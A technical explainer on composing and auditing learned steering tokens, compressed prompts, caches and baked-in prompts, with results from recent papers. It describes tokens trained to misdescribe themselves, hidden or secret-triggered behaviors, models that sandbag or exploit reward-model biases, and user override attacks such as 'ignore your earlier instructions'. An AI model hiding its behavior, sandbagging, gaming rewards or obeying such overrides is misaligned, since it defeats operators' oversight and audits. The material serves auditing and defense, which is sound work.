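Learned tokens can interfere with each other through attention in two ways. First, attention weights add up to 1, so adding a token reduces the weight on the others. If a position in the reply puts half its attention on *a*, and the operator adds a token *b* with an equally high score, each gets only a third. Second, the later token attends to the earlier one. If *a* comes before *b*, the keys and values of *b* from the second layer on differ from those it had in training. Those of *a* stay the same, because *a* can't attend to later text. Swapping the tokens changes the keys and values of *a* instead, so the order can affect the result.

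### A token trained to join other tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (ACL, July 2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues address this by training on pairs. Training has two stages, and the model's weights stay frozen throughout.

In the first stage, they train one token for each of 15 behaviors by distilling a one-sentence instruction, such as "Answer in French". The instruction, or the token that replaces it, comes after the user's question. Each instruction is written in ten ways so that the token doesn't depend on one phrasing.

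In the second stage, the researchers freeze these tokens and train only a joining token, which goes between two behavior tokens. The teacher now reads both instructions. The joining token has to help the pair work together without changing either behavior token. This stage uses 11 of the behaviors. The other four (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences) have their own tokens but appear only in the tests, in what the researchers call unseen combinations.

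A penalty keeps the joining token from turning into a copy of a behavior token:

L = L_distillation + 0.5 × Σ_b cos(e_join, e_b)²

Here e_join is the joining token's vector, e_b is a behavior token's vector, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles. If the joining token had a similarity of 0.6 to the French token and 0 to the others, the penalty would add 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the loss. Without the penalty, a joining token similar to the French token might do well on training pairs that include French but push answers toward French in other combinations.

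The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met every constraint at once, in percent. Each combination had 1,000 test questions, and the results are averages over all possible orders.

| Method | Pairs, seen | Pairs, unseen | Triples, seen | Triples, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Behavior tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
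| Tokens with the trained joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Joining token plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The joining token was trained only on pairs, so its results on triples test whether it generalizes. On unseen combinations, it beat written instructions by about five points for both pairs and triples.

The drop from seen to unseen combinations must partly reflect harder held-out behaviors, because written instructions, which involve no training on combinations, also fall by 19 points on pairs. One example is German in title case, which is hard because German already capitalizes all its nouns.

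On their own, the 11 seen tokens worked 94.7% of the time on average. If failures were independent, pairs would succeed about 90% of the time (0.947²) and triples about 85% (0.947³). With the joining token, pairs succeeded 90.9% of the time and triples 83.1%, close to those rates. When tokens were placed side by side, the rates were 81.3% and 59.6%, so interference lowered success by roughly 8 points for pairs and 25 for triples.

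Adding written instructions gave the best result on triples, but it brings back the text that the learned tokens were supposed to replace. The extra text hardly matters when each instruction is one sentence, but for a prompt of several thousand tokens it would cancel the reduction in length.

The evidence is weaker for the penalty than for the joining token. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% when the joining token started from the embedding of "and", but by only 2.2 points when the token started from zero, the researchers' default. A penalty weight of 0.25 did worse than no penalty, and a weight of 1 did worse still. The irregular pattern suggests that much of the difference is variation between training runs, so an operator should try several runs before choosing a weight.

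### How much the order matters

Radevski and colleagues also report order variance, which is a range and not a statistical variance. For each combination, they take the difference in accuracy between the best order and the worst, then average these differences over all combinations. If the six orders of three tokens succeed 70%, 66%, 64%, 58%, 51% and 45% of the time, the mean is 59% and the order variance is 25 points.

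On Qwen3-8B triples, order variance was 55.8 points for tokens placed side by side, 25.5 for the joining token, 18.1 for written instructions and 15.2 for both together. The paper's other tables give lower values for the same model (21.2 for the joining token and 15.1 for instructions), but order still matters less for instructions than for the joining token. Some of the range comes from chance. With 1,000 questions per order, the best and worst of six equally good orders would differ by about four points if their errors were independent.

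For pairs, the joining token was slightly more consistent than instructions (5.3 points compared with 7.8). The problem therefore grows with the number of tokens.

Because order affects the score, an operator who always uses the same few tokens can look for a good order and keep it. The joining token averaged 59.5% on unseen triples, but the best order of each combination averaged 70.7%. The operator then needs to test the chosen order again on new questions, because choosing the order with the highest score inflates that score.

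### Other models and a fourth behavior

The next table gives accuracy on unseen triples in percent, with order variance in brackets.

| Model | Written instructions | Joining token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 (15.1) | 60.7 (22.7) | 58.0 (18.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 (15.1) | 59.5 (21.2) | 62.9 (12.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 (11.2) | 68.0 (13.9) | 69.2 (6.2) |
| Llama3-3B | 33.8 (8.7) | 33.9 (18.7) | 43.4 (10.6) |
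| Llama3-8B | 40.2 (13.6) | 39.5 (19.2) | 52.9 (11.0) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5 (14.5) | 35.5 (35.9) | 37.2 (17.1) |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9 (7.3) | 28.4 (12.3) | 37.5 (6.4) |
| Gemma3-4B | 21.1 (6.1) | 18.8 (14.0) | 26.7 (8.2) |

Combining tokens with instructions beat instructions alone on all eight models. The joining token alone clearly beat instructions only on the Qwen models and SmolLM3, and on every model it depended more on order than instructions did. A larger Qwen model wrote the answers used in training, which may have favored the Qwen students.

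Training on triples as well as pairs left accuracy nearly unchanged on Qwen3-8B and lowered it from 68.0% to 63.9% on Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then trained a token for a fourth behavior, wrapping the answer in JSON (a structured data format), and tested combinations of four behaviors on Qwen3-14B. The joining token met all four constraints 53.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for written instructions and 67.5% for the two together. Order variance, the average gap between the best and worst orders, was 60.0 points for the joining token and 19.5 for instructions. Radevski and colleagues take the result as strong evidence that the token has learned a general way to combine behaviors. However, its high order variance is a reason not to rely on it to combine four behaviors.

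All these tests use constraints that a program can check and that apply to the whole of every answer, such as length, language, letter case and number of sentences. A behavioral prompt contains many rules that apply only in certain situations and may need a person to judge, such as a ban on quoting prices to large groups. The tokens in these tests replaced single sentences, while the Behavior-Equivalent Token of Dong and colleagues replaced whole prompts. Tokens that each hold dozens of rules could interfere with one another much more.

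### Merging adapters

Merged adapters did badly in the same comparison. Radevski and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter per behavior on the same data as the tokens, then merged the adapters with DARE. This method sets each entry of an adapter to zero with probability *p* and divides the remaining entries by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average change the same. With *p* = 0.5, a change of 0.02 becomes either 0 or 0.04. DARE then averages the resulting adapters. Zeroing entries first is meant to reduce conflicts between the adapters' changes.

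The order of the adapters makes no difference, which is an advantage over tokens. But accuracy on unseen triples was only 17.6%, compared with 33.2% for tokens placed side by side. The answers were still coherent, and those that met the constraints scored 4.6 out of 5 for quality. The merged model therefore tended to write good answers that ignored some of the rules, which a general quality check would miss.

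Steering the model's activations did even worse. Adding one activation vector per behavior met both constraints in an unseen pair 0.5% of the time, and the output was mostly broken. The researchers chose each vector's strength by testing one behavior at a time, so the sum may have been too strong.

### Training several new words together

An alternative is to train the tokens together from the start. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds new words to a frozen model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trains their embeddings on example answers. The words then go into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer".

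One experiment jointly trained three words: one for answers shorter than the model's usual ones, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. These goals were chosen because they conflict. A shorter answer, for example, has less room for numbers. When an example answer met several goals, the training data also included requests that used the corresponding words together, so the words were trained on shared examples.

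The table shows the percentage of answers that met each goal, depending on which words the request contained.

| Words in the request | Shorter | More numbers | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 73.6 | 33.3 | 72.2 |
| Numerical | 4.7 | 96.9 | 10.2 |
| Probable | 62.8 | 28.7 | 66.7 |
| Short, numerical | 39.5 | 89.1 | 55.1 |
| Short, probable | 65.9 | 14.7 | 74.0 |
| Numerical, probable | 3.9 | 76.7 | 24.4 |
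| All three | 38.8 | 46.5 | 67.2 |

Joint training didn't remove the conflict. The "numerical" word worked 96.9% of the time alone but 46.5% of the time with the other two. Hewitt and colleagues score each combination with a harmonic mean, which is 0.48 for all three words and 0.39 for a prompt containing five example answers. The words' advantage came from one goal, higher probability under Gemini, which is hard to show by example. For "short" and "numerical" together, the example prompt did slightly better.

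The harmonic mean can also hide failures, because it combines three separate rates. Only 38.8% of the answers to the full request were short, so at most 38.8% can have met all three goals. An operator should count the answers that meet every rule at once, as in the steering-token study.

Another of their experiments tested pairs of new words from a set of five, including words for flattery and for single-sentence answers. With one fixed wording in training, the paired words closed 52% of the gap between the model's default behavior and the training examples, averaged over both concepts. With more varied wordings, they closed 76%. Some of those wordings paired the new word with an ordinary one ("both natural and ___"), which may have helped it work alongside another word in the same request. But the gain is not reliable, because these runs were also about ten times longer, and adding a term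 that limited the size of the embeddings brought the figure back to 54%.

### Joining caches trained separately

Researchers have tested larger combinations with trained key-value caches, which store documents instead of rules. Eyuboglu and colleagues aimed to make two caches work together without joint training, and report that a model with two joined caches can answer questions that need both. Later work found that this breaks down with more caches.

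In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) trained caches on individual patients' records for Llama-3.1-8B. Each question concerned one patient, so the other patients' caches could not help answer it. Accuracy was 60% with only the right cache loaded. It was 3.8 points lower with two caches (a difference that could be due to chance), 16.9 points lower with four and 26.3 points lower with eight.

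About half of the loss with eight caches came from duplicated start-of-text markers. A normal input has one marker, which draws a lot of attention, but each cache had its own, so the combined input had eight. Removing the extra seven recovered 13.8 of the 26.3 points lost. Removing all eight made the model choose the same option every time. Positions can also clash when caches are joined, because each cache starts at position 0. According to *Knowledge Packs* (2026), the second cache has to continue from where the first ends. Both problems are worth ruling out before attributing losses from joined learned vectors to training.

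Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, tested up to 20 caches on the same kind of records with Qwen3-8B. Caches trained in isolation scored 73.6% when the model had only the right one, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was lower than the 37.5% the model scored with no records at all.

Their remedy is to load a random number of other caches alongside the right one in a quarter of the training examples, which trains the caches to work when they share the model's attention. Accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%, nearly the same as with the right cache alone. Accuracy reached only 56.4% when training kept just ten caches in memory at a time, so training probably needs about as many caches as the operator plans to load.

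Shepard tried a related remedy, basing 30% of each cache's training conversations on other patients' records, but accuracy with eight caches still fell by 22.5 points. Shepard's setting differs from that of Hardalov and colleagues in several ways, including the model and cache size. One difference that seems especially relevant to learned tokens is that Hardalov and colleagues loaded the other trained caches, while Shepard changed only the text that each cache learned from.

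Shuffling the 20 jointly trained caches did not affect accuracy. This is consistent with the fact that caches store keys and values for every layer, so no cache attends to another, whereas a learned input token attends to the tokens before it. An operator who needs several compressed prompts in varying orders might therefore do better with caches, though these results concern facts in documents, not rules.

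### Baking one prompt after another

Prompts stored in the weights can be combined by training them in one after another. Bhargava and colleagues baked in a news item about the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, and then one about his release on bail. They scored the model on 20 questions about both events.

| What the model was given | Baked into the weights | Written in the prompt |
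|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 5% | 5% |
| Arrest only | 55% | 65% |
| Release only | 57.5% | 70% |
| Both items | 77.5% | 80% |

The second round of training didn't erase the effect of the first, and the result was nearly as good as giving the model both items as text. This is an easy case, because the second item mentions the arrest and so reinforces the first. With only 20 questions, the difference between 77.5% and 80% is too small to mean anything.

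Baking in prompts one after another has an advantage over training two tokens separately, because the second prompt trains on a model that already contains the first. But the result also depends on the order. In preliminary tests, baking "Joe Biden is staying in the race" and then "Joe Biden is dropping out of the race" gave a different model from the reverse order. The order mattered less for unrelated prompts. A company that bakes in a general policy and then an exception to it should therefore retest both after every later round.

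### Compressing a prompt that is already compressed

Nesting can mean compressing text that has already been compressed, putting one tagged span inside another, or making one party's rules subordinate to another's, and each kind requires separate evidence.

Compressing in stages is sometimes called hierarchical gisting. A compressor turns each part of a long prompt into gist tokens, then turns those into fewer gist tokens. Radevski and colleagues name two 2025 projects as examples, one by Tarasov and colleagues and *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* by Petrov, Sandler and colleagues.

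Petrov and colleagues' results give reason for caution even with a single stage. They confirmed with Gemma2 2B that gisting works on instructions of about 20 tokens, even at 10 times compression, but errors rose sharply on passages averaging 163 to 3,475 tokens. On two of the datasets, the model did almost as badly as with no passage, even when it had one gist token for every token of text and only needed to copy. Simply averaging neighboring activations roughly halved the error rate on three of the datasets.

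They trace part of the problem to a delay. In an ordinary model, the user's question can attend to a layer's output from the prompt in the next layer. With gisting, the gist token has to attend to that output first, so the information reaches the question one layer later. Their improved method, GistPool, moves the gist activations down a layer to remove the delay. It also spreads the gist tokens through the text and uses separate weights for compression. A second stage of ordinary gisting would presumably add another layer of delay.

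Losses would also compound across stages. If each stage compressed its input by a factor of 4 and kept 90% of the prompt's benefit, two stages would compress the prompt by a factor of 16 and keep 81%. That would beat the 63% that Dai and colleagues' compressor kept at the same ratio in a single step. But 90% is optimistic for the second stage, because its input is much denser than ordinary text.

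### Putting one tag inside another

Control tokens could nest like brackets. A developer might tag a whole story as fiction and one character's speech within it as angry. Both tags should apply during the speech, and only the fiction tag should still apply after it.

The tagging methods of Korbak and colleagues don't support nesting, because each sentence or line has one tag and the next tag replaces it. The joining token doesn't either, because it combines behaviors in a flat list and can't apply one to only part of an answer, for example to keep product names in English in a French reply.

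The closest evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used requests of the form "not *concept 1*, but it is *concept 2*", where the ordinary word "not" should apply only to the first learned word. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, depending on the training. Half of each score measures the absence of the unwanted concept, so a model that ignored both words would still get about 50%, but 89% is hard to reach unless the wanted concept appears most of the time. This suggests that ordinary grammar can limit what a learned word applies to within a sentence, but long tagged passages would need their own test.

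Training true nesting would require labels at two levels, with many examples in which the outer tag still applies after the inner one closes. The server would also have to track which tags are open. It could then allow the anger tag inside fiction and block it elsewhere.

### Ranking one party's rules above another's

Nesting can also mean that a company's rules override a business customer's rules, which override users' requests. A learned token has no built-in rank, so user text can compete with it.

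Whether the operator puts a learned token before or after the user's message could matter. The Behavior-Equivalent Token comes before the message, so a user can write "ignore your earlier instructions" after it. Steering tokens come after the message, so their keys and values can depend on what the user wrote, unlike those of the Behavior-Equivalent Token.

Shepard tested a related conflict, in which a stored document contains an outdated fact and a correction arrives separately. Whether the model used the correction depended mostly on how the correction was worded. When the correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it in 93% of cases. When the correction gave the new value with a label but did not name the question, the model used it in 11%. Whether the correction came as text or as cached vectors made almost no difference, and trained caches showed the same pattern. A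 false correction that named the question worked nearly as well as a true one.

These tests concern facts, and a rule may be harder to override because the model has been taught to obey operators. But the tests suggest trying an attack that contradicts the exact rule at issue. A user who writes "For this refund request, the limit is 90 days" may have more success than one who just says to ignore the rules. Training data can help if some of the practice queries try to override the prompt and the teacher refuses, because the token is then trained on those refusals.

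### Testing a combination

An operator can test a set of tokens in five steps, using the triggers and near misses from the fidelity test for each rule:

1. Test each token alone. Multiply the success rates to get a rough prediction for each combination. Tokens that succeed 95% and 92% of the time should both succeed in about 87% of answers if they don't interfere.
2. Test every pair in both orders, with both original texts in one prompt as the baseline. Besides scoring each token's rules separately, record how often all of them hold in the same answer.
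3. Test the full set in every order, and report the worst order as well as the average. Choose one order for deployment and test it again on new queries.
4. Test pairs of rules that conflict. Decide beforehand which one should win, then check that it wins in both orders. For example, a token that asks for detailed answers should give way to one that sets a 120-word limit.
5. Have users contradict each token, with general requests to ignore the rules and with specific ones that name the rule. Repeat this with the full set loaded, because a token that resists alone may give way when it has to share attention.

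Three tokens have six ordered pairs and six full orders, so testing each arrangement on 300 queries produces 3,600 answers. Five tokens have 20 ordered pairs and 120 full orders, which produce 42,000 answers. Eight tokens have 40,320 full orders, so the operator can test only a random sample. That sample could miss a bad order, so the server should reject any order the operator hasn't tested.

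## Auditing what a learned token does

The tests for single rules and for combinations both start from a list of rules, which the operator can copy from the original prompt but an auditor may not have. For example, a new engineer might find that a server puts a vector of 4,096 numbers at the start of every conversation, and that the person who trained the vector has left. The engineer might want the text that the vector replaces, evidence of what it does, or a way to remove it and compare the model's answers. How many of these are available depends on where the prompt's effect is stored.

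| Stored form | Source text | Evidence of behavior | Removal and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned token | Only if someone filed it, or if the model can recite it from the token | Answers with and without the token, and the model's own description of it | Leave out the vector and start a new conversation |
| Compressed cache | Only if someone filed it, though some compressors can roughly decode their own output | Answers with and without the cache | Discard the cache, which restores the original model only if training the compressor left its weights alone |
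| Separate adapter | Only if someone filed it | Answers with and without the adapter, and tools that describe weight changes | Unload the adapter |
| Merged weights | Only if someone filed it | Answers from the changed model, and tools that describe weight changes | Load the earlier weights, if they still exist |

A token's clearest advantage is that it is easy to remove. Every form in the table risks losing the source text, because none of them stores it as words.

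The Behavior-Equivalent Token is a partial exception. Dong and colleagues train it together with a reconstruction token *r*, so an engineer who kept *r* could place it after the learned token and have the model write out the prompt. This would help identify a forgotten token, but it is weak evidence of behavior, since memory tokens can make a model recite a prompt without following it. The recitation could also be deliberately misleading, because the training loss has separate parts for recitation and behavior. A developer could in principle use a different prompt for each, so that the model recites a harmless prompt but follows another one.

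### Asking the model what a new word means

In October 2025, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model can explain a token it has never seen defined. They used neologism learning, which trains only the embeddings of new words.

The study trained new words for seven behaviors on Gemma-3-4B. For each behavior, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times in the desired style, which gave 2,100 examples. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single". The loss, a variant of DPO, favors the example answer over the model's default answer and also raises the example's probability. Training only to raise the examples' probability worked less well, especially for a word meant to make the model overuse "like".

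The researchers then asked the model about the new word, a step they call self-verbalization. In the short version, the model listed synonyms. In the long version, it answered 12 questions, such as what responses of this kind are like, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers supplied the first few words of each answer so that the model wouldn't avoid the question.

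A model can make up a false description of a new word, so plug-in evaluation tests the description. It replaces the new word in the request with the description, runs the same test questions, and calculates the gap closed. This calculation uses the training examples' average score in place of the full prompt's, which the fidelity test uses.

For single-sentence answers, the default is 42.9 sentences and the training examples average 1.2. The synonym "statement" brought the average down to 7.0 sentences, so it closed (42.9 − 7.0) / 41.7, or 86% of the gap. These are the results for all seven behaviors, in percent of the gap closed:

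| Trained behavior | Learned word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Overuse of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The long descriptions work surprisingly well for a model of this size that was not trained to describe its own embeddings. Single synonyms are much weaker, and their average depends heavily on the "statement" row, without which it would be 15%.

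The description failed for the word that makes the model overuse "like". In the training examples, "like" made up 9.0% of all words, compared with 0.3% by default. With the description, the model reached only about 3%. The description specified a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone, with fillers such as "like". The word's embedding was initialized as a copy of the one for "single", and the model's synonyms for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Both the description and the synonyms apparently reflected the embedding's starting point more than what training had added. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini mentioned fillers because Gemma used "like" so often in its questionnaire answers, not because Gemma described the habit. An auditor could notice the same thing by reading a few ordinary replies.

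The 127% for wrong answers has a different problem. The training examples were answers with factual errors or fatal flaws, but the description is an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or truncated sentences. Both kinds of reply get a high score for being wrong, although a user may believe a false date but can spot gibberish at once. A plug-in score covers only what the scorer measures, so two different behaviors can look the same.

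### A synonym that only machines recognize

The experiments began when the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the single-sentence word. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then gave a list that included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or 65% of the gap. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4.

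Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has a similar effect on models but that people would see as unrelated. A reviewer who read the list without testing it would probably have discarded "lack", along with the false story about Greek. Plug-in evaluation is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a description sounds sensible.

Each of these words stood for one behavior, but a token that replaces a system prompt may carry dozens of rules, so the plug-in evaluation needs to score each rule separately, using the same triggers and near misses as the fidelity test. It also needs the original prompt as a control, because if the model follows a rule 60% of the time with the full text, even a perfect description can't be expected to do much better.

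### Why the nearest words can mislead

A simpler way to read a vector is to look up the vocabulary words with the most similar embeddings. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that these words can be almost anything. They trained soft prompts for five text classification tasks on GPT-2 models, mostly the 774-million-parameter version. Besides the usual task loss, they added a penalty for moving away from a text of their choice:

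L = L_task + γ × distance(soft prompt, embeddings of the chosen text)

With a penalty weight of γ = 0.01, the soft prompts' nearest words had about 94% overlap with the chosen text on average across the tasks, and accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to soft prompts trained without the penalty. The 62 chosen texts were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. In one case, the nearest words formed a line of computer code, and the soft prompt sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, compared with an average of 50.3% for soft prompts trained without the penalty.

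A learned token's nearest word may not reveal what the token does, because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1), and similarity were measured by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The vectors (3, 2) and (3, −50) both score 3 for "good" and less for "bad", so both read as "good", but they give the model's layers very different inputs. Khashabi and colleagues argue that deep networks can use such differences to produce almost any behavior. In their tests, a penalty that pulled learned prompts toward a chosen text reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. Matching the true description of a task was no easier than matching an irrelevant text.

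They describe how someone could exploit this. A company could sell a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and show customers that the words nearest to its vectors describe a fair ranking by qualifications. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority group, and customers wouldn't notice if their test applicants included nobody from that group.

The reason the nearest-word method fails doesn't apply directly to self-verbalization, where the vector goes through all the model's layers before the model describes it. But a dishonest developer could still make the model misdescribe a token by adding questions about its meaning, with false answers, to the training data. Hewitt and colleagues tested only tokens that nobody had trained to mislead.

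### Unreadable prompts that work

Turning the token's effect back into text doesn't guarantee a readable result either. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, to generate 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary prompts. They then searched for other strings of tokens that made those answers as likely as possible, which minimizes the KL divergence from the original prompt. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt and replaced tokens one at a time.

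The results were mostly garbled, but across all 100 prompts they were closer in effect to the original than GPT-4's readable guess 92% of the time. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a KL divergence of 16.3. The search found a string of word fragments ending in a misspelled "effect", with a divergence of 4.4. The researchers call these strings evil twins. Many also work on other models. GPT-4 rated the response as fully answering the original prompt for 75 of the 100 strings on Gemini Pro, but for only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

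An auditor could run the same search on a learned token by sampling answers and looking for text that explains them. Judging from these results, the text that fits best would be hard to read. Adding a preference for fluent text didn't bring the searched prompts any closer to the originals. GPT-4 guessed without measuring the divergence, so the comparison is a little unfair to it, and its paraphrase would probably satisfy most users. Small differences in wording also raise the divergence, even when they don't matter for the rules in a behavioral prompt.

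### What a description can prove

A description that passes plug-in evaluation is sufficient to produce the measured behavior in that model on those queries, but it may still be incomplete. For example, a hotel's token might make answers friendly and short but also steer guests toward expensive rooms. A description that mentions only the tone and length would score high on both and omit the steering, which is what an auditor most needs to know about.

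Failure is harder to interpret because the description may be false, or it may be accurate but the model may not follow it when it appears as text.

Descriptions are most useful for deciding what to test. If the model's account of the hotel token mentions expensive rooms, the auditor can test the token with queries about room choice. The token may also cause behaviors that the description leaves out.

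When the source text is still available, an auditor can also look for unexpected behavior without specifying it in advance. The auditor runs a large sample of ordinary queries, measures the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions under the full prompt and under the learned token at every position in the answers, and reads the passages where it is largest. This finds differences that no rule-by-rule test covers, but only on the sampled queries. If a behavior occurs in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of containing a case. The sample would almost certainly miss a behavior triggered only by a secret code.

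### Tools that put activations into words

A token works by changing the model's activations, so an auditor can also try to read them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Part of the training is close to what a token audit needs, because the oracle answers questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it sets, using activations from a conversation that had that prompt. Sometimes it gets only the activations from the user's message and the reply.

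In the most relevant test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model received an instruction in base64, an encoding that people can't read at sight. The model followed the instruction but had been trained never to reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier interpretability method. In another test, models hinted at a secret word that they had learned not to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An auditor who relied on the oracle would still miss about two in five hidden instructions and four in five secret words.

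The wrong answers are hard to recognize, because the oracle often gives an answer even when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right. It also cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may pass a test by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. If a token makes the model reply in French, an oracle could report "French" by recovering the words of the reply, which the auditor can already see. A better test uses a rule that hasn't yet affected the conversation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts,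 so their answers can omit information that is present in the activations.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question about it. One model writes the description, a second model rebuilds the activation from it, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use them before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, they revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

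The descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims on Qwen3-8B with a short final stage of training that rewards true statements and penalizes false ones. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training also made the descriptions less useful for some audit tasks, even as the reconstructions kept improving. As with compressed prompts, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a representation keeps the information its user needs.

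They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. An auditor with a removable token doesn't have to predict this, because they can run the same queries with and without the token.

### Tools that describe a change to the weights

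When a developer has trained a prompt into a model's weights, an auditor can ask the model what changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of small weight changes with known effects, then trained one LoRA adapter to make a changed model describe its own change. In their main test, each change gave the model a favorite topic that appeared only after a secret three-digit code.

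In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much wider range of behaviors, and added a training stage that favors accurate reports over invented ones. Both teams made most of their training models by giving a model a system prompt, collecting its answers and fine-tuning on them. This is essentially off-policy context distillation, so the adapters should be well suited to finding distilled prompts.

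Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published online, measured how each model's response to harmful requests had changed, and trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same.

| Study | What the adapter had to report | Result | Comparison |
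|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | The hidden topic, on Qwen3-4B | 4.76 out of 5 | 1.21 when asking the model directly |
| Goel and colleagues | The secret code | 0 of 100 | 0.1 of 100 expected from guessing |
| Shenoy and colleagues | One concealed behavior in each of 56 models | 59% | 53% for the next-best tool |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 52 behaviors in one model | 16 found | 2 found without the adapter |
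| Yoshida and colleagues | Side effects in new models and new risk categories, Qwen3-14B | 56.3% | 48.4% for always giving the commonest answer |
| Yoshida and colleagues | The same, Gemma3-12B | 51.9% | 51.0% for always giving the commonest answer |

The adapter scored high on hidden topics in a test very similar to its training, but scored 1.25 out of 5 on models trained on news stories. Finding a behavior also doesn't reveal what triggers it, as the failure with secret codes shows. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backward from a behavior to its trigger may be a harder problem.

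The 59% is fairly generous, because an automated investigator with access to the adapter made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct. For someone auditing a long system prompt, 16 of 52 is probably the more relevant result, since it comes from one model with many behaviors. That model had learned to exploit a reward model's biases. The adapter revealed many of the resulting behaviors but never the goal behind them.

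False alarms are common too. Two models in the study deliberately underperformed on tests. The adapter reported this behavior in 33.0% of their responses, and in 15.8% of responses from models that had only other hidden behaviors. If an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model underperforms on purpose, one positive report raises that to about 10%, which is enough to justify more tests but not to reject the model.

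Yoshida and colleagues' results matter most for behavior nobody thought to test, and they are weak. When both the model and the type of risk were new, the adapter beat always giving the most common answer by about eight percentage points on Qwen3-14B but only one on Gemma3-12B, and it was wrong more than 40% of the time on both. On familiar types of risk it was right more often (72.6% and 60.6%), but its lead was still only seven or eight points. An operator should therefore measure refusals directly after distilling a prompt into the weights, even if the model reports no change.

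These adapters describe changes to a model's weights, so none of them can explain a token learned on a frozen model. That leaves the auditor with the model's own description of the token, the activation tools and the removal test.

### A worked audit record

No tool can reliably recover a prompt from its compressed form, so the operator should record evidence of the token's behavior when training it. This invented record for a hotel's token shows how many answers followed each rule with no prompt, with the full prompt and with the token.

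| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Version 7, full text attached; SHA-256 hash starts with 4be190c7 |
| Token | One vector of 4,096 numbers; file hash starts with a27f03d5; random seed 3 |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; hashes of all weight files; server version and number format |
| Training queries | 150 from ordinary traffic, 60 about large groups, 20 near misses; all queries and teacher answers attached |
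| Friendly tone, 60 queries | 42 / 58 / 58 |
| Under 120 words, 60 queries | 21 / 57 / 55 |
| No prices for groups over 12, 300 triggers | 15 / 294 / 291 |
| Price given to smaller parties, 100 near misses | 99 / 97 / 84 |
| Removal test | 200 queries in new conversations without the token; all answers match the original model's |
| Model's description | Mentions tone and length, but not group prices |
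| Largest differences from full prompt | Questions about families of five to eight |
| Decision | Do not release; add near misses and retrain |
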